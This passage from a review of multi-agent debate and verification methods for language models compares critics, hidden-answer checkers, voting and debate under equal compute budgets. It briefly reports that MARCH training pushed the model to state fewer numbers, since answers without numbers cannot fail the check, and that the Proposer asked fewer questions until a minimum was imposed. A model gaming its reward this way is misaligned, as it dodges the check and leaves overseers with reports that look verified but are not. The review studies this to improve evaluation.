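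They report that their condition predicts the direction of the effect for all nine types of task in the study, and that it never wrongly predicted a benefit in 19 published comparisons. This support is weaker than it seems, because they mostly rated the critic's accuracy as "high" or "low" from the nature of the task instead of measuring it. Where they do give a number for detection, it is the precision after the debate, which is part of the result that the condition should predict. The inequality follows from its assumptions, but nobody has tested it with a critic whose accuracy was measured beforehand.

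### A generator that agrees with almost everything

Transcripts of 50 writing tasks show how the critic did harm. It was instructed to find errors and challenge every claim, and it raised an average of 23.5 points per task. Claude, as the generator, agreed with 95.3% of them. Of the operations Claude added as a result, 48.1% addressed real problems in the data and 51.9% addressed problems that didn't exist.

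This is another form of over-flagging. Precision, the share of columns chosen for cleaning that needed it, fell from 46.1% to 35.3%, while recall, the share of problem columns the system found, hardly changed. A critic with a fixed checklist raised only about three issues per task, and precision with this critic rose to 51.2%.

The checklist did badly, however, on a task that involved filling in missing values. One item required the proposed value to already appear in the table. Valid answers often didn't, since the value was missing, and the check wrongly rejected 66.3% of them. Requiring evidence can therefore cause false alarms when a correct answer wouldn't have that evidence.

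The debate lowered scores by 6.3 points on tasks where Claude alone had done very well and raised them by 3.2 points on tasks where it had done badly. This fits the condition, because a good result contains more correct items that the debate can make wrong. But some of the pattern would appear even with a useless critic, because scores on tasks chosen for unusually high or low results tend to move back towards the average when a model does the tasks again.

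*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) isolates the effect of accepting objections too readily. In its test, a model receives a list of possible errors from an earlier check and decides which steps of a mathematical proof are wrong. The model did worse than a plain judge with no list when told to treat the list as true, but better than that judge when told to examine each entry in the same list.

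Critics can also accept answers too easily. *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a small Gemini model that challenged another model's answers but then accepted any confident reply.

### A critic that runs code

Parmar and colleagues tried six differently worded critics on the writing task, and none gave a significant improvement. They then let the critic write short programs and run them on the table. Instead of asserting that a column contains duplicates, it could count them. In one version, the generator also had an instruction to act only on objections that cited specific data. These are the results for Claude:

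| System | Operations that name an existing column |
|---|---|
| Generator alone | 81.4% |
| Generator alone, checking its own work with code | 80.1% |
| Separate critic without code | 74.3% |
| Separate critic with code | 81.7% |
| Separate critic with code, and a generator that acts only on cited data | 86.7% |

The last system scored 5.3 points higher than the generator alone, the only significant improvement over a single agent on this task. The generator did not improve when it checked its own work with the same tools. Parmar and colleagues conclude from this that a separate critic is essential.

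The experiment doesn't quite establish that. The paper describes it as a two-by-two design that crosses a separate critic with the use of code, but the best system also has a third feature, an instruction to ignore objections that aren't backed by data. Without that instruction, the critic with code scored about the same as the generator alone. Nobody tested a single agent that could change its work only where its own code had found a fault. Filtering out unsupported objections may therefore matter more than having a separate critic.

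The filter's effect on the generator is clearer. In the earlier tests without code, the same instruction cut the generator's agreement with the critic from 95.3% to 60.3% and the operations it proposed per task from 13.3 to 9.4. Without being told to be selective, Qwen3 235B accepted only about 60% of objections. It scored 93.0% with a critic that ran code, compared with 90.7% alone and 79.3% with a critic that couldn't run code. Parmar and colleagues take this as a sign that good evidence and a selective generator are both necessary.

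The 5.3 points have limited practical value because a few lines of ordinary code could compare each operation with the table's column names and remove every invalid one, without any critic. The result is more useful as evidence about how objections work than as a reason to build this system.

### Hiding the answer from the checker

Self-checks fail partly because models are more likely to accept a wrong answer when it is their own. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small and medium-sized models answer questions about medical images and then judge proposed answers. The models accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers on average. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own, even though the judging took place in a new conversation that didn't identify the answer's source. Giving the same model a separate role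 as critic may therefore not be enough to make its judgments independent.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MARCH*, try to prevent this by hiding the answer. Their method is a way of training a model to answer from documents, and one model plays three roles:

1. The Solver reads a question and the retrieved documents and writes an answer.
2. The Proposer reads only the answer and turns each important number in it into a question. If the answer states that 50 people will take the bar exam in Beijing in 2025, the question is how many people will do so.
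3. The Checker receives these questions and the documents, but not the Solver's answer. It has to state its evidence before each reply, or reply "Cannot answer" if the documents don't contain the number.

A program then compares the Solver's numbers *a*<sub>*i*</sub> with the Checker's numbers *â*<sub>*i*</sub> and assigns a reward:

*R* = 0 if *a*<sub>*i*</sub> = *â*<sub>*i*</sub> for every *i*, and −1 otherwise

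Training makes the Solver's and the Checker's successful responses more likely. It needs no reference answers.

A single mismatch fails the whole answer, so one false alarm by the Checker can reject a correct answer. If an answer contains five correct numbers and the Checker independently gets each one wrong 5% of the time, about 23% of these answers fail. Li and colleagues reduce this risk by having the Checker answer several times and taking the most common reply. A milder penalty, proportional to the share of mismatches, gave worse results (an average of 55.5% against 61.3% across seven tests).

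The trained model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, gave answers consistent with its documents much more often. The average share of answers that another model judged consistent rose from 55.2% to about 75% on RAGTruth and a similar test. On a test with long documents, the share rose from 57.1% to between 80% and 85%, depending on the training data. Accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 35.0% to about 55%.

These figures are probably somewhat too high, because Li and colleagues saved the model at many points during training and reported the version with the best average on these same tests. Two of their tables also give different starting scores for the same part of RAGTruth (48.7% and 28.7%).

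The training also encouraged the model to give fewer numbers, because the check covers only statements with numbers and an answer without any can't fail. The Proposer asked fewer questions as training went on, but requiring at least three questions per answer largely stopped the decline.

A question can also repeat an error from the hidden answer. In one of the paper's examples, the Solver writes that a symptom affects 52–59% of patients with a form of parkinsonism. The documents report 52% for one group of patients and 59% for another. The Proposer asks for the lower and upper ends of the range, the Checker finds 52 and 59, and both match the Solver's answer, although the documents give no range.

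Li and colleagues didn't compare their Checker with one that could see the answer, so their results don't show whether hiding it made a difference. Jin and colleagues tested this with their image questions. When a model answered a question wrongly and then answered it again without seeing its first answer, the second answer repeated the error or was compatible with it 79.0% of the time.

A proposed alternative, MirageCheck, tests each answer that the model has accepted. It generates a rival answer, then a neutral question about the visible difference between the two. A fresh copy of the model examines the image and answers that question without seeing either answer. The system then determines which answer the observation supports. The table gives averages over six models and five datasets, calculated from the published balanced accuracy and acceptance rates.

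| Check | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model sees the answer and judges it | 27% | 16% | 11 |
| The model answers again without seeing it | 10% | 5% | 5 |
| The model describes the image first, then judges the answer | 41% | 26% | 16 |
| MirageCheck | 60% | 38% | 22 |

Hiding the answer made the check worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Tying the verdict to a specific observation doubled that ability, although MirageCheck also rejected more than a third of the correct answers. Hiding the answer may work better in MARCH, because its Checker looks up one number in a text, which is easier than interpreting an image.

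The condition from data cleaning shows when such a check would be useful. An early version of MirageCheck withdrew 2,809 (23.9%) of the wrong answers that the model had accepted and 1,064 (12.1%) of the correct ones. However, more than half of the accepted answers were wrong. If more than about two-thirds had been correct, the same check would have withdrawn more correct answers than wrong ones.

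### When a system finds no evidence

A rule that requires evidence must also specify what happens when there is none. *Beyond Component Strength* (Krishnan, 2025) studied a retrieval system that can decline to answer. One model answers from a collection of 57 documents, and another checks each claim in the answer against them. Krishnan added a web search for questions that the collection covered poorly, a second checking model, and confidence thresholds that varied with question difficulty. If either checking model found a claim unsupported, the system was supposed to decline.

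The test had 50 queries. Fifteen were ordinary questions, of which the collection covered only eight. Ten were harmless questions about computer security that resembled attacks, such as what a prompt injection is. The other 25 were attempts to manipulate the system, which it should refuse.

| System | Queries | Labelled as hallucination | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic system | 25 | 0% | 40% |
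| With a second checking model only | 25 | 40% | 0% |
| With all three additions | 50 | 40% | 2% |

Krishnan reports that the additions did nothing separately but together cut the share of declined queries from 40% to 2%. The paper's warning about labels casts doubt on this. The basic system answered all ten security questions with a reply that it didn't have enough information, and these replies counted as declining. With a second checking model, it gave the same replies, but the program labelled them "unsupported" and counted them as hallucinations. This relabelling accounted for the entire apparent hallucination rate of 40%.

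The full system has the same 40% in the same column, so its low rate of declined queries could have the same cause. The two rates also cover different sets of queries, because the basic system's figure leaves out the attacks. Krishnan states that the full system refused 34% of the attacks, which would be at least eight queries, but its 2% rate means it declined only one query out of 50. Some refusals must therefore have had another label. The study is a good warning about measurement but doesn't show that the three additions work better together.

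One remedy is to record missing evidence separately. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a system that checks whether another agent has met a list of criteria. The system can report a failure based on verified evidence. If it runs out of time first, it still reports a failure but marks the evidence as missing. Readers can then tell a proven fault from an unfinished search. This would have helped in the *HALLMARK* test, where GPT-5.1 treated an empty search as proof that an academic reference was fake.

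How much evidence a system requires also affects which mistakes it makes. *FactReview* (2026) describes a system that checks claims in scientific papers, partly by running the papers' code. With a lenient standard, its rate of false support was 10.4% and its coverage was 84.7%. The normal, stricter standard lowered false support to 6.8%, but coverage fell to 77.6% because more claims stayed unverified.

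### Evidence can be wrong too

An objection can cite evidence and still be wrong. *Beyond QASecClaw* (2026) tested this with JBMC, a program that searches Java code for inputs that break a stated rule. On 32 tasks, a language model without JBMC's output gave an average of 12.7 correct verdicts and 1 incorrect one, and left the rest undecided. With the raw output, it decided more tasks, but its incorrect verdicts rose to 7 as its correct ones rose to 22.0.

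Some of JBMC's counterexamples don't occur when the code runs. In a separate test on 111 tasks, the researchers ran each counterexample and accepted only those that broke the rule. All 89 definite verdicts were then correct, and the other 22 tasks stayed undecided.

A model may also cite evidence without relying on it. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) found that fact-checking models often kept their verdict after researchers removed the passages that supported it. The verdicts seem to have been based partly on what the models had learned in training.

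The evidence rules in these systems differ mainly in how much they verify:

| Rule | What the system verifies | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| ColMAD's checked quotations | The quoted words appear in the source | A real quotation that doesn't support the point |
| BLUEmed's correction pairs | The expert has named a wrong term and a replacement | An invented correction to a correct note |
| Objections that cite data (Parmar and colleagues) | The generator judges whether the objection cites specific data | Code that tests the wrong thing |
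| Numbers found again in the documents (MARCH) | Two independent readings give the same number | Errors without numbers, and misleading questions |
| Counterexamples that someone runs (*Beyond QASecClaw*) | The fault really occurs | Faults that the tool can't reproduce |

BLUEmed's rule is the weakest, because a model can satisfy it by inventing two terms, as the Gemini version may have done. An exact quotation is harder to invent, but it shows only that the words appear in the source. Running a counterexample tests the objection itself, but another agent usually has to judge whether the evidence supports an objection to a clinical note or a historical claim.

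Thorough checks are also slow. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a system in which several agents use tools to collect evidence for each verdict. Using it to check an agent's work during a task made the task take about ten times as long.

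## Whether the gain comes from debate or from extra computation

A hybrid usually makes more model calls, runs more searches and reads more sources than the systems its developers compare it with. BLUEmed makes four to six model calls per note and draws on two websites, while each single agent in its main comparison draws on only one website. Any of these differences could raise accuracy even if the agents' arguments didn't help.

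### What a fair comparison needs

To isolate the effect of debate, researchers would have to give a simpler system the same resources. For BLUEmed, they could give GPT-4o passages from both websites and run it repeatedly and independently on each note until it had used as many tokens as the hybrid. A program would then count the verdicts and apply BLUEmed's final rules. They could also set the number of votes needed to flag a note so that both systems had the same false-alarm rate. The system with the higher recall would then be the better checker.

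Published comparisons meet only some of these conditions. Wang and colleagues compared MADAM-RAG with a single prompt containing all the same documents, but the prompt used one model call and MADAM-RAG used about twenty. In the Tool-MAD tests, no single agent could search both sources. Motger and colleagues found that developers of debate systems had mostly settled on one narrow design by convention rather than systematic comparison.

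An equal number of calls doesn't mean an equal amount of text, because debaters also read one another's messages. According to *Think More or Read More?* (2026), earlier work on token budgets leaves these messages out of the account. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calculates how many independent answers cost as many tokens as one debate:

*k* = *nT* + (*T* − 1) × *n*(*n* − 1) × *r*

*n* is the number of agents, *T* is the number of rounds, including the first answers, and *r* is the share of an independent call's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. The formula assumes that each agent reads only the other agents' latest messages. With three agents, three rounds and short prompts (*r* = 0.5), the nine debate calls use as many tokens as 15 independent answers. If retrieved passages fill most of the prompt (*r* = 0.1), the same debate uses about as many tokens as ten independent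 answers.

Debate and voting don't always need to use exactly the same amount of computation to be compared. If debate loses to a vote that uses less computation, that already counts against debate, but if debate wins, the vote might have caught up with more samples.

### Why discussion among similar agents may cancel out

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect little from discussion. In its model, an agent has a weight for each possible answer and gives that answer with a probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer, including itself.

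Suppose five identical agents start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. If all five answer correctly, the weights become 8 and 2, and each agent's chance of being right rises to 80%. If only one does, the weights become 4 and 6, and the chance falls to 40%. On average, three answer correctly, which gives weights of 6 and 4, or 60% again. If *p*<sub>*t*</sub> is an agent's belief in the right answer after round *t*, then

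E[*p*<sub>*t*</sub> | everything up to round *t* − 1] = *p*<sub>*t*−1</sub>

Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale. The belief can rise or fall in any one debate, but its expected value doesn't change.

Voting does help in this example. A majority vote on the five agents' first answers is right 68% of the time. After one round of discussion, that falls to 67%. All five agents have responded to the same first answers, so they are more often wrong at the same time.

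The theorem makes the strong assumption that the agents are identical and each one sees every answer, or more generally that an agent's belief matches the average belief of the agents it hears from. It also assumes that an answer counts the same whatever argument comes with it, so a proof has no more influence than a guess. Real models may respond to the arguments, which could make debate more or less accurate than the theorem predicts. In the experiments, the average accuracy of individual agents stayed nearly flat on most test sets, but for Qwen2.5 7B it fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic over five rounds.

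Using different models doesn't necessarily change the average either. Suppose one agent is right 80% of the time and another 40%, and each agent's weights add up to 10. After one round, their expected chances of being right are about 77% and 43%, so the average is still 60%. If the weaker agent's weights add up to only 1, its answers shift more easily and the average rises to 65%. If the stronger agent's weights add up to 1 instead, the average falls to 55%. In this example, mixing models therefore helps only if the more accurate agent's answers also shift less easily.

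The result fails more directly when agents get new evidence. An agent that finds a passage naming Peru's current president can change its belief because of that passage, regardless of how many agents gave each answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if all agents start with the same information, their messages add no information about the answer. The agents might still use that information better, as a single agent might with more time to think. Discussion can offer more than extra thinking time when agents have different evidence, when an outside check filters their changes, or when different models make different mistakes. BLUEmed, MADAM-RAG and Tool-MAD all give their agents different evidence.

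### Votes and debates with the same models

Choi and colleagues tested groups of five agents on seven question sets. Qwen2.5 7B averaged 72.1% alone, 73.8% in the best of nine debate settings and 76.9% with a vote on the answers the agents gave before any debate. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%.

Qwen's gap comes entirely from one set of 100 arithmetic questions, on which the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%. On the other six sets, the vote scored 73.2% and the debate 73.4%. Llama's vote still leads by more than two points when the arithmetic questions are excluded. With three GPT-4 agents on four sets, the vote and a single round of debate scored within a point of each other.

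The way a program extracts the final answer from agents' responses can change whether debate or voting scores higher. With the method that Du and colleagues had used, debate beat voting on school maths problems by 75.3% to 67.0%. When Choi and colleagues told each agent to write its answer in a fixed format, voting won by 94.0% to 88.7%. Some early evidence for debate may therefore reflect a program's failure to recognize correct answers.

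Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also reanalysed nine published studies. In 123 comparisons, a multi-agent system had beaten a single answer from one model. In 53 of those, it did not beat a baseline that combined several independent answers, although most of these 53 original leads were small enough to be due to chance. Across 474 comparisons with such baselines or budget-matched ones, the multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower on average. But six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these figures don't show how often debate fails in general.

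PACE also includes a new test of Llama 3.1 8B on 250 exam questions. Five copies debating for three rounds scored 56.7% and used 19,571 tokens per question. A vote among 16 independent answers scored 58.1% and used 13,982 tokens. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but the debating copies all agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

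Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, limited the number of thinking tokens, the text a model writes while reasoning. In their debate, two agents shared the budget that a single agent could use alone. These are average accuracies for four models on two sets of questions that require several facts:

| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Debate |
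|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% |

Debate was clearly ahead only at the lowest budget, where neither system could reason usefully. The budget also doesn't count the text that agents read, and this omission favours debate.

The best result for debate came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the table. On MuSiQue, debate beat a single agent by 44.4% to 41.3% with a budget of 1,000 thinking tokens, and by 47.0% to 41.9% with 5,000. Telling the single agent to look for ambiguities in the question before answering raised its score to 45.5% at the higher budget but hardly changed it at the lower one. The Gemini budgets are approximate because Tran and Kiela couldn't measure all of the model's thinking. Multi-agent systems also did better in one of the nine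 studies in the reanalysis, by two points at similar cost, but that study contributed only two configurations.

### A vote doesn't cure over-flagging

Most of these tests measure accuracy, not false alarms. A majority vote makes a model's more common verdict even more common, so it can worsen over-flagging. BLUEmed's debate-only system flagged 79% of the correct notes. If each run independently had a 79% chance of flagging each correct note, a majority vote over five runs would flag 93% of them.

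Requiring all five runs to agree would lower the false-alarm rate to 31%, but recall would fall from 87% to 49%. Recall would then exceed the false-alarm rate by less than 20 points, compared with 36 for the hybrid. Repeating the debate therefore probably wouldn't reproduce the hybrid's result.

### Dividing the evidence or giving it all to one agent

In the PACE experiment closest to a hybrid, each agent had different evidence. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B had to choose among four candidates. All five agents saw four facts that favoured a wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six facts that favoured the right one. The group therefore had enough evidence to find the right answer, but no single agent did.

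| System | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Vote among five agents that don't communicate | 7.7% |
| Vote over 30 such calls | 1.0% |
| Debate | 18.2% |
| Debate with messages taken from other cases | 24.8% |
| Random choice | 25.0% |
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% |

The debate beat a vote that used about as many tokens, but the agents did even better when they read messages about unrelated cases, so the gain may not have come from sharing evidence. The unrelated messages made an agent more likely to abandon the wrong candidate, while real messages from agents that had made the same mistake reinforced it. All five agents mentioned all of their private facts in only 6% of the cases.

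A single agent with all the evidence did far better than the debate and used 777 tokens instead of 23,604. The task was artificial and the model was small, but the result shows why the single-agent baseline for a hybrid system should receive every document that the debaters receive.

Tran and Kiela make the same point theoretically. Messages that agents write from a set of documents can't contain more information about the answer than the documents do. A single agent could still do worse if it uses a long or damaged text poorly. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the tokens in the context with random ones, several agents working in sequence beat a single agent. But the single agent still did better when they added irrelevant sentences on the same topic, which is closer to ordinary retrieval noise.

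### Voting over retrieved passages

Xie and Sun (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucination on Hallucination in RAG via Ensemble Voting*, replaced both of DRAG's debates with independent work. In their system, VOTE-RAG, three agents each write a search query and the system pools the results. Three agents then answer from the whole pool without reading each other's answers, and the system returns the most common one. The table shows the percentage of exact answers with Llama 3.1 8B on 500 questions per set.

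| Test set | Plain retrieval | VOTE-RAG | DRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 38.2 | 37.2 | 36.8 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8 | 61.1 | 60.8 |
| PopQA | 37.6 | 38.9 | 38.6 |
| 2Wiki | 14.8 | 28.6 | 28.8 |
| HotpotQA | 25.8 | 29.8 | 30.8 |
| StrategyQA | 62.6 | 61.6 | 69.2 |

VOTE-RAG scored within a point of DRAG on five of the six sets, using only six model calls per question. Debate may therefore contribute little to DRAG's large gain on 2Wiki. With five agents and ten calls, about as many as DRAG makes, VOTE-RAG scored 30.1 on HotpotQA and 62.4 on TriviaQA.

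DRAG's 7.6-point lead on StrategyQA is probably too large to be chance. It may come from having one debater answer from memory, since Llama scored slightly higher on this set without documents than with them. A vote that included some agents without documents would show whether the lead comes from the debate or from the answers given from memory.

The paper's numbers also raise doubts. Xie and Sun describe rerunning DRAG, but all six of its scores are identical to those Hu and colleagues published. Two of VOTE-RAG's three leads can't come from a single run, since 61.1% of 500 questions would be 305.5 right answers. Xie and Sun also state that DRAG gets worse with seven agents, but the table meant to show this has no DRAG results.

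A single agent that searches repeatedly is another strong alternative, as Korn's comparison with MADAM-RAG showed. Iter-RetGen beat both DRAG and the three-agent VOTE-RAG on the three single-fact sets, but it scored far below VOTE-RAG on 2Wiki.

### Adding agents to a retrieval system

*Multi-Agent Coordination Strategies vs Retrieval-Augmented Generation in LLMs* (Radeva, Popchev and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with groups of three on 100 questions from a United Nations handbook on farming and climate. The groups worked in four ways: they combined all their answers into a summary, revised one answer in turn, had a manager merge two drafts, or returned the answer with the highest confidence score. The three models had seven or eight billion parameters.

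All 16 multi-agent systems scored lower than a single agent, by 4.8% to 35.4%, and 14 of the differences were statistically significant. For one model, Granite 3.2 8B, the researchers also gave all agents the same passages instead of letting each search separately. Scores rose by 5.9% to 17.5% but stayed at least 14% below the single agent's.

Coordination probably didn't cause these losses. The confidence-based system returns one agent's answer unchanged, so it should do about as well as a single agent even if the confidence scores are meaningless, but with Mistral 7B it scored 25% lower. The role prompts, which Radeva and colleagues generated with an AI assistant, may have made the answers worse. The score also depends largely on how closely an answer's wording matches a reference, which probably penalizes a long summary of three answers. None of the four methods was a real debate, and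 the test didn't measure hallucination directly.

Training can improve a group of agents without any debate. Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, trained one model to play three roles. The first clarifies the question, the second selects passages from a fixed set, and the third writes the answer. All three roles receive the same reward:

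*R* = α*R*<sub>task</sub> − λ*H*

*R*<sub>task</sub> measures how closely the answer matches a reference, and α and λ set the balance between the two terms. *H* is a small network's estimate of the risk of hallucination, based on the strength of signals inside the model. The network was trained on pairs of true and false answers. The penalty is meant to discourage answers that get the main fact right but add unsupported details. In one example, a system correctly dates the Eiffel Tower to 1889, then adds a count of its rivets that isn't in the passage.

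On RAGTruth, the system with the new reward had a lower share of answers with unsupported claims than the best earlier multi-agent system. The difference was 10.7 percentage points with Qwen3 8B, 5.6 with Llama 3 8B and 3.3 with Llama 2 13B. Both systems used several trained agents, so the comparison suggests that the new reward helps, but it doesn't test whether using several agents does.

### What the extra calls cost

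| System | Cost per item |
|---|---|
| BLUEmed | 4 to 6 model calls, about $0.04 |
| VOTE-RAG, three agents | 6 model calls |
| VOTE-RAG, five agents | 10 model calls |
| DRAG, on StrategyQA | 10.4 model calls and 2.1 searches |
| MADAM-RAG, three full rounds | About 20 model calls |
| Data-cleaning debate (Parmar and colleagues) | About 4 to 7 times the tokens of one agent |
| Debate without documents in PACE | About 22 times the tokens of one answer |

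Plain retrieval needs one model call per question. If DRAG makes about ten on every dataset, the extra calls give 14 more right answers per hundred questions than plain retrieval on 2Wiki, but slightly fewer than plain retrieval on Natural Questions. Debate also takes longer than a vote with the same number of calls, because each round must finish before the next can start, while agents that vote independently can all run at once.

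### Old models

Researchers tested BLUEmed, MADAM-RAG, DRAG, Tool-MAD and PROClaim on models from 2024 and 2025. The newest, GPT-5.2, was used in one version of BLUEmed and is about a year old. The strongest models of late 2026 are well ahead of all the models tested.

Better models could gain less from debate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives a threshold for this from two probabilities. Let *a* be the chance that a wrong agent becomes right in a round, and *b* the chance that a right agent becomes wrong. If both stay constant, discussion raises the agents' average accuracy only when it starts below

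*p*\* = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

With *a* = 20% and *b* = 5%, the threshold is 80%. Agents that start at 60% rise to 65% after one round, while agents that start at 90% fall to 87.5%. A stronger model might also be better at recognizing a good argument, which would raise *a*, lower *b* and move the threshold up.

The evidence on newer models is mixed. When Tran and Kiela compared several generations of Gemini without a token limit, one agent usually did slightly better than a sequence of agents in each generation. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in their equal-budget test, gained the most from debate on MuSiQue.
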